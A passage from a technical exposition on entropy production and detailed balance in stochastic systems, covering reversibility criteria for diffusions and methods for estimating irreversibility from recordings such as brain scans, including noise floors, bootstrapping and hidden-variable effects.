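The drift carries probability along, and the noise spreads it from dense regions to sparse ones. Dividing the current by the density gives the local mean velocity,

v = a − D∇log p.

The current velocity at x is the average velocity of the system as it passes through x, counting both arrivals and departures, whereas the drift is the average over departures only.

The reversed film has the same density and the same noise, but the opposite current, so its local mean velocity is −v. The forward drift is v + D∇log p and the reversed drift is −v + D∇log p, which differ by 2v. Over a time dt, the forward and reversed steps from x therefore follow two bell curves with the same covariance, 2D dt, and with means that are 2v dt apart. The divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their means, measured relative to the covariance:

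½ (2v dt) · (2D dt)⁻¹ · (2v dt) = v·D⁻¹·v dt.

Averaging over the steady state gives

e = ⟨v·D⁻¹·v⟩.

The simplest case is an angle that advances at an average speed w with noise of strength D. Every angle is equally likely, so the local mean velocity v equals w, and the entropy production is w²/D.

Da Costa and Pavliotis prove the formula under broad conditions, including for noise that acts only in some directions, as long as v always lies within those directions. If it doesn't, the entropy production is infinite. *Entropy Production and Reversibility Criteria for Stochastic Evolution Equations* (Duan, Zhang and Zimmer, 2026) extends the formula to a class of systems with infinitely many coordinates, such as those whose state is a function.

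### Kolmogorov's theorem on reversible diffusions

The entropy production is zero exactly when v is zero everywhere, that is, when a = D∇log p. If the noise has the same strength D in every direction, the drift is the gradient of D log p. Conversely, if the drift is −∇V, the density proportional to e^(−V/D) has no current, because D∇p equals −p∇V. *Stochastic Geometric Mechanics in Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2022) credits Kolmogorov with the result that a diffusion with uniform noise is reversible if and only if its drift is a gradient. The potential must also rise steeply enough far away for e^(−V/D) to have a finite integral, or the system never settles into a steady state.

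If the noise is uniform and the record covers the complete state, zero entropy production implies that the drift is the gradient of a potential, which is the claim in the first section.

When the noise is uneven, a reversible system's drift need not be a gradient. Gao, Liu and Liu (2024), in *Some properties on the reversibility and the linear response theory*, prove that for a constant D the system is reversible exactly when D⁻¹a = −∇U for some function U, and p is then proportional to e^(−U). This requires the Jacobian of D⁻¹a to be symmetric, which a tester who knows the drift and the noise can check without working out the steady state. If the noise strength varies from place to place, the tester first subtracts the divergence of D from the drift, because that part of the drift only compensates for the variation.

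The condition has the form of gradient descent, a = −M⁻¹∇U, in the metric M = D⁻¹. In the first section the tester had to choose the metric, but here the noise determines it. O'Byrne and Cates (2024), in *Geometric theory of (extended) time-reversal symmetries in stochastic processes*, develop this geometry and show that the continuous counterpart of the cycle affinity is the rotation of the drift, measured in this metric.

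Three small linear systems show how drift and noise combine. For two variables with drift (−ax − by, −cx − dy) and independent noise of strengths D₁ and D₂, a formula from Godrèche and Luck (2018), in *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*, reduces to

e = (cD₁ − bD₂)² / [(a + d)D₁D₂].

Suppose two beads are each tied to their own anchor and to each other by springs of stiffness 1, and each moves at a velocity equal to the force on it. The drift is (−2x + y, x − 2y), the negative gradient of the springs' energy. If one bead is in a liquid twice as hot as the other's, the noise strengths are 1 and 2, and the entropy production is 1/8, so the system is irreversible even though its drift is a gradient.

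Suppose the drift is instead (−2x + y, 2x − 4y) and the noise is unchanged. The cross-derivatives are 1 and 2, so the drift is not a gradient. But D⁻¹a = (−2x + y, x − 2y) is a gradient, so the entropy production is zero.

Correlated noise can also make a system irreversible. Suppose x and y relax towards zero at rates 1 and 2 without affecting each other, and their noises have equal strength and a correlation of 0.5. The full version of Godrèche and Luck's formula gives an entropy production of 0.11. Both variables respond to shared shocks, but the effects last longer in x, so the joint record has a direction in time. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (2017) makes the general point that correlated noise can break detailed balance even when the noise has the same variance in every variable.

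According to *Fluctuation Properties of Steady-State Langevin Systems* (2007), a linear system satisfies detailed balance if and only if some choice of coordinates makes both its drift matrix and its diffusion matrix diagonal. In those coordinates, a reversible linear system is a set of separate one-dimensional systems.

### The spiral with noise

Add noise of strength D in both directions to the first section's spiral, and let the decay rate be k:

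x' = −kx − wy + noise, y' = wx − ky + noise.

The steady state is a round bell curve with variance D/k in each direction. Its log-density is −k(x² + y²)/(2D) plus a constant, so D∇log p is (−kx, −ky), which is the inward pull. Subtracting it from the drift leaves v = w(−y, x), the rotation. The average of |v|² is w² times the average of x² + y², or 2w²D/k. Dividing by D gives

e = 2w²/k.

The entropy production does not depend on the noise strength, because stronger noise blurs the direction of motion but also pushes the point further out, where the rotation is faster. It grows with the square of the rotation rate w. For k = 1, it is 0.02 when w = 0.1 and 2 when w = 1.

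Baiesi and Di Terlizzi (2026), in *CYNAR*, use a less symmetrical version as a test case. A trap pulls a particle with strength 1 along y and strength α along x, while an extra force of strength Φ drives it around the trap's elliptical contours. The entropy production is (1 + α)Φ². When α = 1, the trap is round and this equals the spiral's 2w²/k with k = 1 and w = Φ.

### How it differs from the asymmetry of the drift

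Entropy production is a poor guide to the size of the non-gradient part of a drift. The table sets it beside the asymmetry ratio λ for the systems above:

| System | Asymmetry ratio λ of the drift | Entropy production |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral, k = 1, w = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Spiral, k = 1, w = 1 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Spiral, k = 10, w = 10 | 0.71 | 20 |
| Two beads at different temperatures | 0 | 0.125 |
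| Independent variables with correlated noise | 0 | 0.11 |
| Drift (−2x + y, 2x − 4y), noise strengths 1 and 2 | 0.14 | 0 |

The second and third rows describe the same motion at two speeds. Entropy production is a rate, so a system that runs ten times faster has ten times as much of it, and comparing systems requires measuring it over a characteristic time of each. For the spiral, the natural choice is the relaxation time 1/k, which gives 2(w/k)² nats. Godrèche and Luck define a dimensionless asymmetry index for linear systems, which equals w/k for the spiral. They show that linear changes of coordinates leave both the index and the entropy production unchanged, but can change λ. In the last row, measuring y in units √2 times as large reduces λ from 0.14 to 0, while the entropy production is zero in both units.

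Entropy production can depend on the noise level, although it doesn't for the spiral. The angle that advances at speed w has an entropy production of w²/D, so with the same drift w = 1, it is 1 when D = 1 and 100 when D = 0.01. As the noise vanishes, the entropy production of any system that keeps circulating grows without limit.

The average also gives little weight to states that the system seldom visits. If the spiral rotates only at distances of more than 3√(D/k) from the centre, where the system spends about 1% of its time, the entropy production is 6% of 2w²/k. The drift in that outer region is still as far from a gradient as it was when the spiral rotated everywhere.

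A system with high entropy production can still descend a function. The spiral with k = 1 and w = 10 has an entropy production of 200, yet its drift lowers x² + y². In any stable linear system with constant noise in every direction, the drift lowers −log p everywhere except at its rest point, however irreversible the system is. Da Costa and Pavliotis point out that designers of sampling algorithms add irreversible motion because it can help the algorithm explore the target density faster. This motion makes the entropy production positive but leaves the target density unchanged.

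### When it equals heat

The name comes from thermodynamics, where entropy production is a physical quantity tied to dissipated heat. The measure used here matches that quantity when the randomness comes from surroundings that stay at equilibrium, such as a large body of liquid at a fixed temperature. Biddle describes the assumption involved, called local detailed balance. It states that for each transition, the logarithm of the forward rate over the reverse rate equals the total entropy that the transition adds to the system and its surroundings. *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Biochemical Systems and Its Application* (Zhang and Ouyang, 2021) shows that the system's own entropy changes at a rate equal to the entropy production minus the ratio of heat flow to temperature. In a steady state that rate is zero, so the heat released per second is the entropy production times the temperature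 and Boltzmann's constant.

The two beads illustrate the agreement. Suppose the liquids have temperatures of 1 and 2, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. The springs then carry 0.25 units of heat per unit of time from the hot liquid to the cold one. The cold liquid gains entropy at a rate of 0.25/1 and the hot one loses it at a rate of 0.25/2, so the total rises by 0.125 per unit of time, which matches the statistical formula.

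Entropy production estimated from a description that leaves out most of the physics can be far smaller than the heat dissipated would imply. For the alga, 0.8 nats per second would correspond to a heat output of 0.8 k_BT per second at room temperature, where k_BT is the typical thermal energy of a molecule. But a cell of its size swimming at its running speed loses roughly five million k_BT per second to drag alone. The estimate is so much lower because it measures only the irreversibility of switching between gaits. When the state is a list of network weights, there is no heat bath, so the number has only its statistical meaning.

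Playing a recording backwards may also be the wrong way to reverse time. Consider a particle with inertia in a liquid at a uniform temperature, a system in thermal equilibrium. If the recording includes the particle's velocity, the reversed recording shows the particle moving against its recorded velocity at every instant, and the entropy production formula gives infinity, as Da Costa and Pavliotis note. Physicists also flip the sign of the velocity when they reverse time, which gives zero, as it should at equilibrium. O'Byrne and Cates add that for a charged particle in a magnetic field, one must reverse the field too, because the moving charges that create it would run backwards.

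They also give an example in which no such correction works. A common model of the bacterium *E. coli* has it swim in straight runs and change direction instantaneously. The real cell tumbles when its motor reverses. If time ran backwards and the motor turned in reverse, the long runs would become long tumbles, and the brief tumbles would become brief bursts of forward motion. The model cannot represent this, so its entropy production still describes films of the model's trajectories, but not the heat that the bacterium gives off.

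## Estimating currents and entropy production from recordings

Estimating a system's probabilities from a finite recording introduces errors that the exact formulas don't have. *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain* (Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the usual procedure with scans of 590 healthy adults, each recorded at rest and during seven tasks. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, and measured 100 regions of the cortex every 0.72 seconds. Lynn and colleagues used only the first 176 measurements of each scan, about two minutes, to match the length of the shortest task.

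### From a recording to an estimate

The tester first checks that the recording is stationary, because settling alone can produce net flows. Lynn and colleagues compared the number of transitions into each state with the number out of it and found no difference beyond noise. This check is less strict than the earlier one, which compares the two halves of each recording. Every visit that begins and ends within a scan adds one entry and one exit, so the totals can differ only because of the states in which scans start and finish. The check would miss a change that reverses halfway through.

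The next step is to choose a few variables, because even if each of 100 regions had only two levels of activity, the brain would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to count transitions between. To draw a map, Lynn and colleagues used the first two principal components, the two combinations of regions that account for the most variation. These captured just over 30% of the variance in the data from rest and a gambling task.

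To estimate entropy production, they sorted the activity patterns of all 100 regions into clusters of similar patterns. Their algorithm starts with two clusters and then splits one cluster at a time, so with unlimited data the estimate would never fall as clusters are added. They stopped at eight, the largest number for which every transition occurred at least once in every task. A transition recorded in only one direction would make the estimate infinite, as with the alga. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues (2025), in their review *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*, describe the common remedy of starting every count at one instead of zero.

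The tester then counts the transitions. When a data set combines many people, the step from the end of one person's scan to the start of the next person's must not count as a transition.

The tester can map where the system circulates with a method that Battle and colleagues proposed in 2016 for microscopic biological systems. The tester divides a plane of two variables into a grid and counts the crossings of each cell's edges in each direction. Suppose that in 100 seconds a system crosses a cell's left edge 30 times rightwards and 18 times leftwards, and its right edge 27 times rightwards and 19 times leftwards. The net rightward rates are 0.12 and 0.08 per second. Their average, 0.10, is the horizontal part of the arrow that represents the cell's current. The top and bottom edges give the vertical part. If the system jumps over a cell between two measurements, the tester assumes it moved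 in a straight line.

In Lynn and colleagues' maps, the currents form a clear loop during the gambling task and are nearly ten times as strong as at rest.

Finally, the tester puts the counts into the formula for entropy production:

e = Σ [(nᵢⱼ − nⱼᵢ)/N] log(nᵢⱼ/nⱼᵢ),

where the sum includes each pair of states once and N is the number of recorded steps, including those in which the state did not change. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate, because it uses the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities.

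### Why a reversible system appears irreversible

The difference nᵢⱼ − nⱼᵢ and the logarithm of nᵢⱼ/nⱼᵢ have the same sign, so no term in the sum can be negative. Chance imbalances therefore add up instead of cancelling. The estimate for a reversible system is zero only if the two counts in every pair happen to be equal.

We can work out the size of this bias. When two counts are close, the logarithm of their ratio is about 2(nᵢⱼ − nⱼᵢ)/(nᵢⱼ + nⱼᵢ). The estimate is then 2/N times the chi-squared statistic that tests for reversibility, and for a reversible Markov chain that statistic averages m, the number of independent cycles. The noise floor is therefore about

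2m/N nats per step.

The earlier three-state record has one cycle and 600 moves, with 120 clockwise and 80 anticlockwise moves on each edge. Its floor is 0.0033 nats per move, far below its estimated entropy production of 0.081 nats per move.

Eight fully connected clusters have 21 independent cycles, so the floor is 42/N. Lynn and colleagues had 590 × 175 = 103,250 steps for each task, which gives a floor of 0.0004 nats per step, or 0.0008 bits per second (a nat is 1.44 bits). With 100 clusters, the floor would be 231 times as high, and most of the counts would be too small for the approximation to be reliable.

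A tester can subtract the bias that limited data adds to the estimate, or remove it by extrapolation. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues describe computing the estimate from 100%, 80% and 60% of the data and plotting it against the inverse of the fraction used. The bias is proportional to that inverse, so extending a straight line back to zero gives the value expected from unlimited data.

### Ways to set the noise floor

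The simplest way to measure the floor is to shuffle the measurements and repeat the calculation. Shuffling removes any direction in time, and when Lynn and colleagues tried it, the currents on their maps vanished. But shuffling also removes legitimate correlations in time, such as a tendency to keep moving the same way for a while, and those correlations can make chance imbalances larger.

Suppose a walker on a ring of three states moves at every step and reverses direction with probability 0.1. Its record is reversible because clockwise and anticlockwise runs are equally common, and reversing time turns one into the other. Over 600 moves, its net displacement has a standard deviation of about 73 moves, compared with 24.5 for a memoryless walker, which chooses its direction independently at each move. The plug-in estimate of entropy production averages about 0.03 nats per move, nine times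 the floor obtained by shuffling. A net displacement of 120 moves would occur about one time in ten, although it is almost five standard deviations for the memoryless walker.

A second option is to simulate a fitted reversible model. The tester generates many records from the chain with averaged counts described earlier and computes the estimate for each. Unlike shuffled data, the simulated records stay in each state for about as long as the real system does. However, a chain fitted to single steps has no memory of direction, so for the persistent walker it gives the same floor as shuffling.

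If the data consist of many separate recordings, the tester can play each one backwards with probability one half, which keeps its memory intact. If the system is reversible, each recording is as likely as its reverse, so the altered data set has the same statistics as the original. The tester can also cut a single long recording into pieces much longer than its memory and treat them the same way.

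Bootstrapping, which means resampling the data with replacement, gives an error bar. Lynn and colleagues drew recorded transitions at random until they had as many as in the original data, repeated this 100 times, and used the spread of the results as the error bar. Each draw keeps the two ends of a transition together, which preserves the currents, so bootstrapping does not provide a noise floor, meaning the estimate that finite data would give if there were no currents.

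Resampling transitions also adds bias, because each draw scatters the counts again. If a three-state record had exactly 100 moves each way on each edge, its plug-in estimate would be zero, but the bootstrap estimates would average 0.01.

This weakens one of Lynn and colleagues' tests. They checked whether bootstrapped estimates of entropy production exceeded the shuffled floor. For a reversible chain with eight clusters, the bootstrap values would average about 0.0019 bits per second and the floor about 0.0008, so a reversible brain would pass too. Their significance test also treats bootstrap samples as independent observations, so drawing more samples makes the result look more significant without adding any data. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues mention a safer practice for some measures, which is to resample whole participants. That also accounts for differences between people and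 correlation between successive measurements.

### The brain at rest and at work

Lynn and colleagues found that entropy production was higher in all seven tasks than at rest. It was highest, at 20 times the resting value, in the motor task, where people moved on instruction. Across the eight conditions, it rose by 0.07 ± 0.03 bits for each physical response the task required.

To separate mental from physical effort, they compared two versions of a memory task that required equally frequent responses. In the harder version, people compared each item with the one shown two items earlier. Entropy production was twice as high as in the easier version, a difference of about 0.02 bits per second. The floor calculated above is 25 times smaller than this difference. Each version of the task occupies only part of the scan, which raises its floor, but the floor would reach the difference only if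 there were 25 times less data.

The order of the tasks by estimated entropy production stayed approximately the same when Lynn and colleagues changed the number of clusters. It stayed exactly the same when they compared sequences of up to six states with their reversals, instead of comparing only single transitions. The estimates did not correlate significantly with head movement, a common source of error in fMRI.

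The results for individuals are less secure. One person's scan has 175 steps, enough to observe every transition among at most three clusters. With three clusters, the floor is 0.023 bits per second, as large as the difference between the two memory conditions in the group data. Averaging each person's estimate over bootstrap samples, as Lynn and colleagues did, adds about 0.07 bits per second. This bias is similar for everyone, so comparisons between people can still be informative. People who made more errors in the memory task had higher entropy production, but the correlation was only 0.14.

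Some of the irreversibility may come from the experiments rather than from the brain's own dynamics. If a picture always comes before the response to it, brain activity will follow that order too. In five tasks with visual stimuli, the strongest currents connected states of high activity in visual areas. These currents were weak in the language task, which used only sound.

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues list several later studies that used other measures of irreversibility, and all of them also found higher values during tasks than at rest. However, the measures rank the seven tasks differently. Most of the studies they review found less irreversibility in sleep and under anaesthetics, but one analysis of monkey recordings found that entropy production rose under anaesthesia. Another group had used a different measure on the same recordings and found the opposite.

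Other work has qualified the conclusion that the resting brain nearly satisfies detailed balance. In *Large-scale cortical functional networks are organized in structured cycles*, van Es, Higgins and colleagues (2025) used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields produced by neural activity and is much faster than fMRI. They sorted the resting activity of 55 people into 12 network states. For each state, they took the intervals between one visit and the next, cut each in half, and checked which other states were more common in the first half than in the second. Together, these asymmetries place the states in a cycle lasting 300 to 1,000 milliseconds.

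They measured the strength of the cycle on a scale where 1 means every transition goes clockwise and 0 means no preferred direction. The average was 0.066, so the brain only weakly favours one direction. Because they had chosen the order of the states to maximise this score, even data without a cycle would score above zero. They therefore shuffled the state labels within each person 1,000 times and searched for the best order again each time. The observed score was higher than the shuffled ones (P < 0.001). The cycle also appeared in two other data sets, of 612 and 79 people, with scores of about 0.05 and a similar order of states.

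The cycle was absent from the shortest fifth of intervals and strongest in the longest fifth, which averaged three seconds. Data simulated from a fitted Markov model reproduced only a small part of it. A test that counts only single transitions could therefore miss most of the circulation. Lynn and colleagues could not have seen this cycle in their scans, because they had filtered out fluctuations with periods shorter than 12.5 seconds.

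### Estimating entropy production without clusters

Clustering discards all motion within a cluster. The alternative is to treat the state as continuous, most directly by estimating the local mean velocity v. The tester divides the space into cells and averages the displacements of all steps whose midpoint lies in each cell. The entropy production is then the average of v·D⁻¹·v, as in the previous section.

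This estimate is also a sum of squares, so it has a positive bias. Baiesi and Di Terlizzi calculate that the bias in each cell is of the order of the number of variables divided by the total time the system spends there. Recording for longer therefore reduces the bias, but filming at a higher frame rate does not. Larger cells also reduce it, but they average away real differences in velocity, and Baiesi and Di Terlizzi found no reliable rule for choosing the size. In a test with three variables, the estimate was almost ten times too high with the smallest cells. The method is also sensitive to measurement errors, since random jitter in the recorded positions looks like motion.

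The program CYNAR splits entropy production into two parts that can be estimated without the velocity. One part, the inflow rate, is the average of s·D·s, where s is the gradient of log p. The other is four times a quantity called the traffic, which comes from the short-time curvature of the correlation functions. These functions measure how closely the system's state at one moment resembles its state a time t later.

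For the noisy spiral with decay rate k and rotation rate w, for example, each coordinate's correlation function is (D/k)e^(−kt)cos(wt). Its initial slope is −D, which gives the noise strength, and its initial curvature is (D/k)(k² − w²). Adding the curvatures of the two coordinates, dividing by D and changing the sign gives the traffic part, 2w²/k − 2k. Adding the inflow rate, 2k, gives 2w²/k, the entropy production found earlier. Faster rotation makes the initial curvature more negative, which is how CYNAR detects it.

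Because one part can be negative, the estimate can fall on either side of zero, so a reversible system doesn't automatically appear irreversible. Baiesi and Di Terlizzi tested this in simulations of the trapped particle described earlier, using records of a million points. With no driving force, their traffic estimate and the exact inflow rate sum to 0.2 ± 0.3, compared with a true value of 0. With a driving force, they sum to 5.0 ± 1.3, compared with 4.8. The ± values are the spread between five pieces of the record. The result barely changed when they added random measurement errors half as large as the particle's typical fluctuations, whereas the local-velocity estimate became orders of magnitude too high.

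In high dimensions, the traffic part alone gives a lower bound. Computing this bound requires only correlations between pairs of variables, and it came close to the true value in simulations of far-from-equilibrium systems with up to 24 variables. CYNAR assumes that the noise has constant strength and that the recording is fast enough to resolve the curvature.

### Fitting the drift

A tester can also infer the drift and calculate the entropy production from it. The simplest version fits a linear model, in which each measurement is a matrix times the previous one plus noise. Using this approach, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues also report higher entropy production in tasks than at rest. The fitted model yields a Jacobian, so the tester can check whether the drift is a gradient and not only whether the system is reversible. However, the model has many parameters. With 100 regions, it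 has 4,950 independent ways to circulate, so its noise floor is 236 times that of eight clusters.

Frishman and Ronceray's stochastic force inference handles nonlinear drifts. It fits the drift as a sum of smooth functions instead of dividing the space into cells. According to Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues, it is accurate in up to six dimensions and also gives the entropy production, but they knew of no application to brain recordings.

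### Bounds from fluctuating currents

A further group of methods uses a single current, such as the net number of steps round a ring. The thermodynamic uncertainty relation, a theorem in physics, states that a steady current with small fluctuations must have a large entropy production behind it. If J is the total current in a time T, then

e ≥ 2 (mean of J)² / (T × variance of J).

For the ring with clockwise rate 2 and anticlockwise rate 1, the mean net number of steps grows by 1 per unit of time and the variance by 3. The bound is therefore 2/3, close to the exact entropy production of 0.69. To estimate the bound from a recording, the tester cuts the recording into pieces and computes the mean and variance of J across them. Chance fluctuations bias the squared mean upwards, which adds about 2 divided by the total recording time to the estimate, the same floor as for one cycle. Some methods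 use machine learning to find the current that gives the tightest bound. The tester then has to evaluate the bound on data not used in the search, because the search also favours currents that are large by chance.

Bebon and Godec (2026), in *Thermodynamic Concentration Inequalities*, limit how far a measured current can stray from its true mean in a record of any length. Standard error bars assume that the estimate follows a bell curve, which can be a poor approximation for short records. Under detailed balance, the mean current is zero, and the probability that a current's time average is at least a in either direction is no more than

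2 exp(−Ta²/4Q),

where T is the length of a record that starts in the steady state and Q is the largest local noise strength of the current. This gives a test that doesn't require the relaxation time or the driving force. For the previous section's steadily advancing angle, Q equals D and e is w²/D. For the probability to fall below 5%, eT must exceed 14.8 nats. The usual bell-curve test would need 7.7, so the guarantee costs about twice as much data.

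Measuring a current that does exist is harder. The recording time that Bebon and Godec give to guarantee a given accuracy is at least 1 + e/λ times as long as at equilibrium, where e is the entropy production in the region observed and λ is the rate at which the system relaxes. For the spiral with k = w = 1, that factor is 3. If the recordings are short and do not start in the steady state, taking more of them does not make up for their length.

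Lanza, Martínez-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally accessible measurement of irreversibility in stochastic systems by categorizing single-molecule displacements*, describe a method that does not require knowing the noise strength. They sort displacements by whether and in which direction they cross a boundary, then compare the distribution of each class with that of its reverse. For a steady state, the divergence between the two distributions is a lower bound on the entropy production. The method uses only the end points of each displacement, so it works on recordings with a limited frame rate. They tested it on a protein that they unfolded and refolded with magnetic forces.

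One can also train a classifier to distinguish recordings played forwards from the same recordings played backwards. If it does better than chance on held-out recordings, the system is irreversible. The test has no upward bias, because a reversible system gives an average accuracy of 50%. It can also use many variables at once. Accuracy can be used to rank conditions by irreversibility, but it does not directly measure entropy production.

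| Method | Data it needs | Reported performance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting between clusters | Every transition observed at least once | Separated all seven tasks from rest with 103,250 steps each (Lynn and colleagues) | Misses motion within clusters |
| Local velocity | Long visits to every cell; little measurement error | Almost ten times too high with small cells in three dimensions (Baiesi and Di Terlizzi) | Depends on cell size |
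| CYNAR | Fast recording; constant noise | 5.0 ± 1.3 for a true value of 4.8, from a million points | Must resolve short-time curvature |
| Fitted drift | Enough data for all its parameters | Accurate in up to six dimensions for stochastic force inference (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues) | Depends on the form of the model |
| Uncertainty relation | Mean and variance of one current | Exact for a steadily driven angle | Only a lower bound |
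| Concentration inequality | Noise strength; a start in the steady state | Guaranteed error rate at any length (Bebon and Godec) | Needs about twice the data |

### When no current appears

A recording that shows no current is evidence of detailed balance only if it is long enough to have revealed one. For one cycle, the amount of data given earlier for detecting an affinity corresponds to an eN of about 16 nats, where e is the true entropy production per step and N is the number of steps. With eight clusters, which have 21 independent cycles, detection takes about 43 nats because the test spreads its power over more directions.

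In the brain study, each person's scan has 175 steps, which with three clusters is enough to reliably detect entropy production only above 0.18 bits per second. In the group data, entropy production was about 0.04 bits per second during the harder memory task. Most individual scans would therefore show no significant entropy production even if every person's brain were as irreversible as the group average.

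The choice of states can also guarantee a null result. *Cage Breaking Far from Equilibrium* (Popowski, Schramma and colleagues, 2026) simulated three self-propelled disks inside a circular wall. It described their arrangement by the height and base of the triangle between their centres, and estimated transition rates between the most common arrangements. When the disks kept their direction over a distance of ten times their radius, the entropy production was (3.7 ± 0.1) × 10⁻⁵ per unit of time. When they changed direction almost at once, it was below 10⁻²², but in that case the model had only two states, so the estimate would have been zero for any dynamics.

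Their second test was more informative. They mapped the currents on a fine grid and computed the circulation around a fixed loop, with error bars from 1,000 bootstrap samples. The circulation was (5.4 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴ for the persistent disks and (−3 ± 7) × 10⁻⁵ for those that turned quickly. The second value is consistent with zero, but within two standard errors it is also consistent with a circulation almost a third as strong as the first.

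## What unseen variables and changing conditions do to the result

A recording rarely contains every variable that affects a system, and conditions may change during the recording. Missing variables usually make a circulating system look reversible. If conditions change, a system that descends a potential can still fail the test.

### Merging two states of a cycle

The earlier record of a three-state loop has 120 clockwise and 80 anticlockwise moves on each edge. If the instrument reports states 2 and 3 as a single state, H, the moves from state 1 into H are the 120 clockwise moves into state 2 and the 80 anticlockwise moves into state 3. The moves back are the 120 clockwise moves from state 3 and the 80 anticlockwise moves from state 2. The merged record therefore has 200 moves each way, and the estimated entropy production falls from 0.081 nats per move to zero.

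The full record's 600 moves carry 48.7 nats of evidence about the direction of time. A third of this comes from moves between states 2 and 3, which the merged record doesn't show. The rest comes from moves into and out of H. Merging cancels that part because it combines an edge that has 40 more entries than exits with one that has 40 more exits than entries.

### Why hiding information lowers the estimate

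The data-processing inequality states that no transformation of data can make two probability distributions easier to tell apart. Entropy production measures how easily a system's forward trajectories can be told apart from reversed ones, so leaving out variables or measuring them less precisely can't increase the measured value.

The proof uses the log-sum inequality. For positive numbers a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂,

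a₁ log(a₁/b₁) + a₂ log(a₂/b₂) ≥ (a₁ + a₂) log[(a₁ + a₂)/(b₁ + b₂)].

Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities of two paths that look identical after merging, and b₁ and b₂ the probabilities of their reversals. The two paths contribute a₁ ln(a₁/b₁) + a₂ ln(a₂/b₂) to the true entropy production. The single merged path contributes (a₁ + a₂) ln[(a₁ + a₂)/(b₁ + b₂)], which is never larger. Summed over all paths, the merged record therefore gives a lower bound on the true entropy production. The bound equals the true value only if the ratio a/b is the same for all paths that merge together.

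If an estimate from partial data is clearly above its noise floor, the whole system is irreversible, but an estimate of zero gives little information about the unseen part. The estimate is only a lower bound, and it can be extremely loose. *Inference in non-equilibrium systems from incomplete information* (Lucente, Baldassarri and colleagues, 2022) mentions a study of how long cows stand and lie. The study could conclude only that a cow uses at least 2.4 × 10⁻²¹ Calories an hour deciding between the two.

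### One variable out of several

Ignoring a variable merges all the states that differ only in that variable. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, this can hide all the irreversibility. Lucente and colleagues show that a recording of any one variable, or any weighted sum of the variables, has the same statistics forwards and backwards. This is because the mean and the correlation function determine all the statistics of such a recording, and the correlation between its values at two times doesn't depend on which came first. The noisy spiral with k = 1 and w = 10 has an entropy production of 200, but the estimate from its x coordinate alone is zero.

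The correlation function of the x coordinate, proportional to e^(−t)cos(10t), oscillates, which is a sign that the system is not reversible. In a reversible system, the correlation functions of positions or states, unlike those of velocities, decay steadily. For the two beads at different temperatures, no analysis of a recording of the cooler bead alone can reveal the heat flowing between them, because its correlation function, 0.625e^(−t) + 0.125e^(−3t), is also that of the sum of two independent reversible variables.

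One solution is to disturb the system. If a brief force displaces the cooler bead by 1, an average displacement of 0.209 remains after one unit of time. In a reversible system it would be 0.249, the slope of the correlation function at that time divided by its initial slope. If experiments are impossible, Lucente and colleagues suggest comparing recordings made under different conditions. This requires knowing how those conditions enter the model.

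### What durations and directions can still reveal

The merged three-state record also contains the length of each visit to H. Amann, Schmiedl and Seifert (2010), in *Can one identify non-equilibrium in a three-state system...*, worked out when the timing of such a record rules out a reversible three-state chain. Their condition is equivalent to saying that the cycle is detectable if the standard deviation of the visit lengths is smaller than their mean. In a reversible chain, visit lengths follow a mixture of decaying exponentials with positive weights, whose standard deviation is never below its mean.

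If the system in the example leaves every state at the same rate, the standard deviation is 1.3% below the mean. Reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 45,000 visits, but the record contains only 200.

Some cycles remain hidden however long the recording is. The earlier irreversible chain with only real eigenvalues has clockwise rates of 1, 3 and 5 out of states 1, 2 and 3, and anticlockwise rates of 10, 2 and 4. If states 2 and 3 are merged, the standard deviation of the time spent per visit to the merged state is 12% above the mean, so a reversible chain could produce the same record. If states 1 and 3 are merged, the standard deviation is 0.3% below the mean, which makes the cycle detectable in principle.

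*Parameter inference and nonequilibrium identification for Markovian systems based on coarse-grained observations* (Wu and Jia, 2024) extends the condition to any number of states. In a four-state example, merging the states into two pairs made irreversibility detectable throughout the plotted range of rates. Merging three states and leaving the fourth visible made it detectable only far from detailed balance. In general, the condition can prove irreversibility but can't rule it out.

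Observing the direction of one transition can be more useful than observing a state. Seifert (2025) explains in *Universal bounds on entropy production from fluctuating coarse-grained trajectories* that, for a single cycle, the sequence of forward and backward moves across one edge gives the exact entropy production. If the instrument in the three-state example shows only the moves between states 1 and 2 and their direction, the next visible move after a clockwise one is also clockwise with probability 0.415, and the next after an anticlockwise one is also anticlockwise with probability 0.123. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1.216, the affinity of the cycle. Multiplying it by the net flow of 0.067 per move gives an entropy production of 0.081 nats per move.

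### The dispute over waiting times

A more general method compares how long a system waits before different moves. In *Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents*, Martínez, Bisker and colleagues (2018) considered records in which the length of a visit to a state can depend on which state comes next. They split the entropy production of such a record into a part from the order of the states, which is zero if the record shows no current, and a part from the waiting times.

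Suppose the system goes from state i to j and then to k. A reversed recording shows it going from k to j and then to i, with the same time spent in j. If visits to j on the way from i to k typically differ in length from visits on the way from k to i, a viewer can use that difference to tell whether the recording is reversed. The waiting-time part averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of visit lengths over all pairs of successive moves and divides by the average time per move. Martínez and colleagues proposed that a positive value reveals broken detailed balance even without a visible current.

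Hartich and Godec (2021), in *Comment on "Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents"*, responded with a reversible system that fails this test. A molecular motor on a grid steps up or down directly, but to step left or right it must pass through an intermediate state that the instrument can't detect. All the rates satisfy detailed balance, and the four directions are equally likely. While the motor is in the unseen state, the record still shows its last visible position, so sideways steps seem to follow longer waits than vertical steps.

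The divergences between the two waiting-time distributions are 0.28 and 0.47 nats, so the method gives a positive entropy production when the true value is zero. Hartich and Godec report 1.5 per unit of time, but this value omits the probabilities of the steps. Including them gives about 0.38.

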